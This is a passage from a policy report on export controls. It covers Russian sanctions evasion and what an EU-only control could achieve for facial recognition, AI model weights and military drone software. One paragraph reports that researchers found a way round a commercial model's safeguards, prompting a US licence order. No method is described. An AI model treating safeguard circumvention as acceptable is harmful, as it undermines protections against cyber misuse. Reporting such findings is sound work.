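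Not all the replacements were second-rate. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that the Japanese brand Tsugami ranked first among Western machine brands exported to Russia through China in 2023 and 2024, and that its shipments grew about 150-fold from 2021 to 2024. The brand alone does not show who sold the machines or what the maker knew. For substitutes in general, Simola cites Russian surveys in which firms often found the quality lower, particularly for Chinese goods, and EconPol (2024) also found a shift towards lower-quality suppliers. No study has measured how lower-quality substitutes affected the accuracy or reliability of Russian weapons.

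Most delays were short. New supply routes appeared within two to four months, and imports from China had begun to recover by late 2022. A few months without parts may have mattered a great deal in the first year of the war, but the trade figures can't show whether any weapons factory stopped. The lasting effects were higher prices and a shortage of some goods, especially chips.

### What European exporters lost

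Germany gave up the most trade. The bans covered about USD 25 billion of its 2021 exports to Russia, or nearly four-fifths of the total. Losing Russian sales of the high-priority goods barely reduced the coalition's overall exports, because Russia had been a small customer. Firms in the Baltic states, Finland, Poland and Sweden depended more on the Russian market.

Evasion reduces these losses as well as the preventive effect. In the earlier model, when *r* is 0.5, exporters lose two sales for every unit kept from the buyer. But if two-thirds of the replacements came from coalition factories, as Egorov and colleagues estimate, those manufacturers kept a third of their original sales, knowingly or not. For every 100 units banned, they lost about 67 sales and Russia went without 50 units, a ratio of roughly 1.3. This is a rough calculation, and intermediaries probably took most of the profit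 from the higher prices.

### What 27 member states could do alone

Since some forty economies could not stop the supply, an EU-only control would have had little chance of doing so, at least for ordinary chips. Germany, the Netherlands, Czechia and Poland were the coalition's largest exporters of high-priority goods to Russia before the war, so an EU ban would have stopped much of the direct trade. But Russian buyers could have ordered the same American, Taiwanese or South Korean chips from a distributor outside the EU. European traders would have lost the business, while Russia would have faced little more than a delay of a few weeks and a modest markup.

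The inference is weaker for other buyers. A government at war will pay almost anything for missile parts, but one with a fixed budget could buy only 45% as much after the 122% price increase in the CEPII study, even if every seller were willing to supply it. So the Russian case may understate what a control of this size would do to a peacetime buyer. An EU-only control, however, would raise prices much less, because American and Asian companies would still compete for the order.

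Those companies might not all take it. Coalition members' lists of banned products matched poorly, and the EU's overlapped very little with those of Canada, Australia and Taiwan. Egorov and colleagues checked whether coalition countries that had not banned a product sold more of it to Russia after others banned it, and found no sign of a substantial increase. But those countries were also sanctioning Russia, and many of their companies had left the country voluntarily. Companies are unlikely to show the same restraint over a product that only Europeans consider dangerous.

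The coalition also had American financial power behind it. India's exports to Russia of one tier of high-priority electronics averaged at most USD 10 million a month in 2023 but reached USD 137 million in August 2024. A senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks in July about handling payments for sensitive goods, and by September the trade was down to USD 7 million. The timing doesn't prove that the warning caused the fall, but Risinger and colleagues consider the episode a good illustration of how effective the threat of losing access to the American financial system can be. European controls without American support would not carry that threat.

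The number of governments in a coalition is a poor guide to how well its controls work. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China on its own, while Russia's machine-tool imports grew despite a coalition that included nearly all of its former suppliers. For an EU-only control, whether the buyer can find another maker matters more than how many member states or other advanced economies refuse to sell.

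## AI systems and models: what an EU-only control could reach

The EU's 2024 AI Act has banned certain kinds of artificial intelligence within the EU since February 2025, but European companies may still sell them abroad. The banned kinds include social scoring (rating people on their behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment), databases of faces scraped from the internet, and software that infers people's emotions at work or at school. The Act does not apply to AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes, so sales of military AI depend on arms-export law.

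The EU has no export control aimed specifically at AI models or facial recognition, so any estimate of what one could achieve has to start with who else sells these products and how easily a refused buyer could switch suppliers.

### The export gap in the AI Act

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to extend the bans to EU companies that sell the forbidden systems outside the EU, but the final law left this out. During the negotiations, Amnesty International's *Lawmakers reluctant to stop EU companies profiting from surveillance and abuse* accused legislators of a "flagrant double-standard" for presenting the EU as a leader in trustworthy AI while refusing to stop European companies from selling rights-violating systems to the rest of the world.

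In May 2026 negotiators agreed on amendments to the AI Act that delay many of its obligations and ban AI that generates intimate images without consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material, but they left the gap on exports open. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by the digital rights network EDRi, Amnesty and others, criticises legislators for ignoring exports again, because companies can still develop systems they may not sell in the EU and profit from human rights violations abroad.

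Amnesty's main evidence of such sales dates from 2020, when it found that three European companies had sold surveillance technology to China (Bacchi, 2020, *EU must tighten rules on surveillance tech exports*). The French company Morpho, which later became part of IDEMIA, supplied facial recognition equipment to the Shanghai police in 2015. Axis Communications of Sweden had sold cameras to Chinese law enforcement since 2012, and Noldus of the Netherlands had sold emotion recognition software to Chinese authorities and universities.

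IDEMIA said the Shanghai system was an old one that identified faces in recorded footage, not live, and that it "did not and does not sell facial recognition technologies to China". Axis pointed to its export control procedures and customer screening. Noldus said nobody could use its software for mass surveillance and that Amnesty had turned down an offer to inspect it. Amnesty later said that French, Swedish and Dutch surveillance systems had been used in programmes targeting Uyghurs, and that Israeli police used a Dutch company's cameras in occupied East Jerusalem.

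An export ban that copied the AI Act would probably have stopped few or none of these sales. The Act regulates identifying faces in recorded footage but does not ban it. It bans most police use of live facial recognition in public places, but not the sale of the software. It does not affect ordinary cameras. Its ban on emotion recognition applies to workplaces and schools, and EDRi points out that police and migration authorities may still use such tools. The ban would probably not cover a university laboratory that studies volunteers' facial expressions either.

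Many of the Act's bans depend on where and why somebody uses a system, which an exporter may not know. The Anti-Torture Regulation avoids this problem for gallows, because a gallows has only one use. A system built for social scoring has nearly as narrow a use, and the complicity argument supports a ban on exporting it whether or not China has its own. Such a ban would probably cost European companies little, since they already can't sell the system in the EU. To stop sales like the three that Amnesty found, the EU would need a separate control on surveillance products that are legal in Europe.

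### When export law already covers AI

Some AI already needs an export licence, although the control lists rarely mention AI by name. Developers make an AI model by running a learning algorithm on training data. This produces weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. In a 2026 analysis for SIPRI, Kolja Brockmann explains that algorithms, data and weights can each count as software or as technology, which here means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

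Software needs a licence if the list describes it, or if its makers "specially designed or modified" it for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology needs one only if it is "required" for a listed item to achieve the performance or functions that put it on the list.

Suppose a company trains software to guide an armed drone towards tanks. The learning algorithm fails the "required" test because other people use the same one to sort photographs of fruit. Raw video of roads probably fails too. A set of images with every tank labelled by type shows a clearer purpose, and the finished model most likely needs a licence. Brockmann suggests looking for such signs of intention at each stage. Arms makers often commission their own training data, which makes the purpose easier to see, but a general model that the buyer adapts later gives officials much less evidence of its purpose.

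Software and technology in the public domain are generally exempt from EU export controls, as is basic scientific research. An AI developer may therefore need a licence to sell model weights privately to one vetted customer, but generally doesn't need one to publish the same weights for everyone.

Enforcement is also difficult because a model can leave the EU by file transfer, without passing through customs. Authorities need audits and digital forensics to prove a violation. Brockmann notes that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters. Cloud services add to the difficulty because, according to SIPRI, governments disagree about whether the licence requirement should apply to uploading controlled software, giving a customer access to it or downloading it.

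Brockmann proposes several measures that would affect exporters differently. Governments could publish guidance on how they apply the two tests, which would help companies comply without restricting any new product. They could specify which uses of AI need particularly strict control, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. They could add sensitive technologies such as facial recognition to the Wassenaar or EU lists. They could also extend military end-use controls, which now apply only where there is an arms embargo, to other risky destinations and users. But he warns that requiring licences for every widely applicable model would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

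### Facial recognition

The EU came close to controlling facial recognition in its last reform of the dual-use rules. The Commission wanted to include "biometrics" in the definition of cyber-surveillance items, but industry and member states feared the effect on European companies, and the final text omitted the word. The Article 5 catch-all may still cover some facial recognition software, but only if it is specially designed for covert surveillance. The EU's guidelines exclude surveillance cameras, though SIPRI thinks the guidelines leave room to control software that analyses data extracted from telecommunications systems.

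A buyer refused facial recognition tools under an EU control would have many other sellers. China is a leading supplier to police forces worldwide. Israel has Corsight AI and Oosto, and the United States has Clearview AI, Amazon and Microsoft. European suppliers include IDEMIA and the Spanish company Herta, which offers crowd-scanning software to police forces, shops and sports venues. In a 2023 paper for the Brookings Institution, Martin Beraja and colleagues counted 201 Chinese export deals for facial recognition and 128 American ones. Deals vary in size, so these figures are not market shares, but they suggest that Europe is far from dominant.

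Buyers can also compare products easily, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests hundreds of facial recognition algorithms from many countries and publishes their error rates. A police force that changes supplier has to convert its stored photographs into the new system's format, which may take weeks or months, but does not have to photograph anyone again. The fraction replaced, *r*, is therefore probably close to 1 for most buyers and highest for China.

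If a control leaves buyers with a worse replacement, that usually counts in its favour. But with facial recognition, lower accuracy can mean more false matches and more arrests of the wrong people, and a less accurate system may still intimidate protesters just as well.

European companies' likely losses are hard to estimate. If IDEMIA's statement is accurate, a ban on sales to China would cost it nothing there. A worldwide licence requirement, however, would affect airports, banks and phone makers as well as police forces. SIPRI notes that governments are reluctant to control technology with so many civilian uses. An entry limited to live crowd-scanning systems would affect fewer customers.

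The United States proposed a narrow entry of this kind in July 2024. It would have covered facial recognition systems "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning" and related software and components. The consultation ended that September, but SIPRI found no evidence that the United States had adopted the rule by November 2025. If the EU and the United States both adopted such a control, buyers would lose two important groups of suppliers but could still buy from China and Israel.

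An AI company could move development abroad more easily than a machine maker could, but export controls could still apply to the move. Once the EU lists a piece of software, emailing its code to a foreign subsidiary counts as an export. The general licence EU001 might allow a company to send it to an office in London or California, depending on how the EU drafted the entry. Programmers hired outside the EU could also write a new version from scratch. But European police forces, airports and banks are large customers, and the surveillance companies that the Commission expected to leave in 2016 mostly stayed.

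Listing a product for export control could reduce companies' other obligations. The EU's due diligence directive requires large companies to address human rights harm connected with their business, but it excludes the distribution of a controlled product once an authority has approved the export. Some arms manufacturers argue that their main duty is to apply for a licence and that the state granting it is responsible for assessing the risks, though several governments disagree. If licensing offices approved facial recognition sales as readily as they approve sales of interception systems, listing could leave exporters with a licence and less duty to address the harm connected with those sales.

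### The weights of general-purpose models

Europe is a minor supplier of general-purpose AI models, the kind that can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Stanford University's AI Index counted 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from China and three from Europe, which makes Europe's share of these about 5%. If European models made up the same share of what a foreign buyer used, an EU control that blocked them all would leave the buyer with the other 95%, even if none were replaced.

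Buyers could very quickly replace models withheld under an EU-only control. The best open-weight model is Chinese, and anyone can download it. The best-known European developer, Mistral AI in Paris, publishes some of its weights and keeps others private. Under the present exemption, a new entry on the EU list would reach only the private ones. The EU could abolish the exemption and require a licence before publication, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish the weights, but argues that export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

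The American encryption controls had some effect because a few American companies supplied the software on most people's computers. No European company has that position in AI. An EU-only control on ordinary model weights would therefore fit the critics' description unusually well, because it would prevent almost nothing and Mistral would lose foreign customers to American and Chinese competitors.

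AI researchers and investors can move more easily than a factory, so some AI development could leave the EU with them. Mistral has a reason to stay, because part of its appeal to European governments and companies is that it is not American or Chinese, and moving to California would weaken that appeal. A new company without such customers would have less reason to stay.

The answer would change if a European developer built a model with a rare and dangerous ability and kept the weights on its own servers. Customers would use the model online without holding the weights, so the developer could end their access at once. EU authorities might still struggle to order this quickly. The weapons and military catch-all in Article 4 of the Dual-Use Regulation covers only certain intended uses, and criminal hacking is not among them. A member state could try to put the model on a national list for reasons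 of public security, but only if the model counted as a dual-use item and the government treated online access as an export.

### Targeting and drone software

Specialised military AI is the most promising of these three products to control, and governments already control much of it. The Wassenaar munitions list has separate entries for software and technology, so a program specially designed for a listed weapon normally needs a licence. European governments assess licence applications against the criteria of the Common Position on arms exports. An EU-only measure would mostly mean refusing licences that other supplier countries grant, or covering civilian software that a buyer wants to adapt for weapons.

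There are many other sellers. American companies such as Anduril and Shield AI make software that lets drones fly and navigate with little human help, Israel has a large industry, and Turkey sells drones with AI functions. The European suppliers range from established arms companies such as Thales and Saab to Helsing, a Munich company founded in 2021 that makes strike drones and military AI. There are no reliable figures for market share, partly because militaries often buy the software as part of a larger weapon and keep the terms secret.

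Replacing this software can take longer than replacing facial recognition, because it has to work with a particular aircraft, its sensors and its radio links, and developers need realistic data to train and test it. As with Turkish drones, the seller can also withhold updates after the sale. These are reasons to expect a delay, especially for a customer already using a European system. But a government that hasn't yet chosen a supplier could instead buy a complete Turkish or Chinese drone that includes the software.

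Civilian software that can be adapted for military use is the hardest part to control. SIPRI notes that the US Army reportedly hired RealNetworks in 2023 to adapt its commercial facial recognition software for small drones on special operations. If a foreign army adapted such software itself, the original seller might have exported it legally as an unlisted product. The military catch-all would help only if the destination was under an arms embargo. Brockmann's proposal to extend military end-use controls to other high-risk destinations would fill part of this gap.

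One option is a stricter rule for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, but SIPRI points out that licensing officials have no treaty or clear norm to establish which military uses of AI deserve especially restrictive treatment. The EU could write its own definition and refuse the sales alone. Other governments might copy the text later, as Switzerland and Britain did with the torture rules, but only if they shared the concern, and several drone exporters see autonomy as a selling point.

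Defence companies also have more reason than most software companies to stay in Europe. Their home governments are customers, control access to classified information and increasingly pay for research. The European Defence Fund now encourages companies to adapt civilian technology for military use. SIPRI recommends requiring recipients of public money for research on dual-use products to run export compliance programmes. This requirement would cover start-ups that have never applied for a licence, and a company that moved to avoid it would risk losing the money.

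Helsing has said it works only with democracies. If it keeps to that policy, an EU ban on sales to dictatorships would take little business from it and would bind competitors willing to make such sales. The makers of execution drugs benefited from a common rule in much the same way.

### What Washington and Beijing have done

Critics of an EU-only control are no longer right to assume, as they often do, that other suppliers of AI models do nothing, although American policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but exempting published weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. In July it encouraged American developers to release open models.

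On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to its Fable 5 model or the related Mythos 5. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the concern was that people could use the model for restricted cybersecurity tasks, such as finding weaknesses in software.

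The order also covered foreigners inside the United States (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had no way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. The government lifted the controls less than three weeks later, but at first cleared Mythos 5 only for American organisations.

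The episode shows how quickly a control on an online model can take effect, and how much it can disrupt the supplier's own country. An EU version could be less disruptive, because EU export law depends on where the recipient is, not on their nationality. But users can disguise their location, and customers who are refused one company's model can usually switch to another, since even in June Anthropic's older models remained available.

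On 16 October 2026, China proposed broader rules that would add 40 technologies to its export catalogue, 23 of them related to AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve China's defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Exports of other technologies on the list would need a licence. The commerce ministry described the revision as routine and not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

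The draft treats open models much more lightly. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that it does not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and that it offers simplified licensing for new open-source exports. The draft does not cover online access either. Companies had to start registering certain transfers on the day of publication, while the ministry consulted on the draft until 15 November. By 22 October the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing, according to a state-affiliated account cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

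| | Published weights | Private transfer of weights | Online access |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Generally exempt | Licence if the weights meet a list entry or a catch-all | National practice differs |
| United States | The January 2025 rule exempted them | The same rule required licences for the largest closed models before its withdrawal | The June 2026 order required a licence for two models |
| China (draft) | Exempt if already public; simplified licensing for new releases | Licence or ban for listed technology | Not covered |

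Neither country's measures would do much to support an EU control on model weights. As long as Chinese developers can publish strong models, a buyer refused in Europe can download one. But AsiaOne also cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. If Beijing imposed such limits, and the strongest American models remained closed, *r* would fall for the most capable models. Europe would still need a comparable model of its own before refusing a buyer mattered much.

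China's proposed bans would mainly protect its own data and state systems, while Amnesty and EDRi want controls that protect people in other countries from European products. A Chinese company could therefore comply with China's draft and still sell facial recognition to a police force to which the EU had blocked exports.

Parallel measures are more likely on cybersecurity. The Chinese commerce ministry said its draft was partly meant to prevent the misuse of AI that can write and alter malicious software on its own. A similar concern prompted the American order in June. In September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. In the earlier payoff table, states refuse to sell a product only if they fear it more than they want the business, and both governments have some reason to fear a model that can attack their own networks. They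 have less in common on crowd scanning by foreign police. The United States proposed a control in 2024 to prevent human rights violations, while China is a leading seller of crowd-scanning technology.
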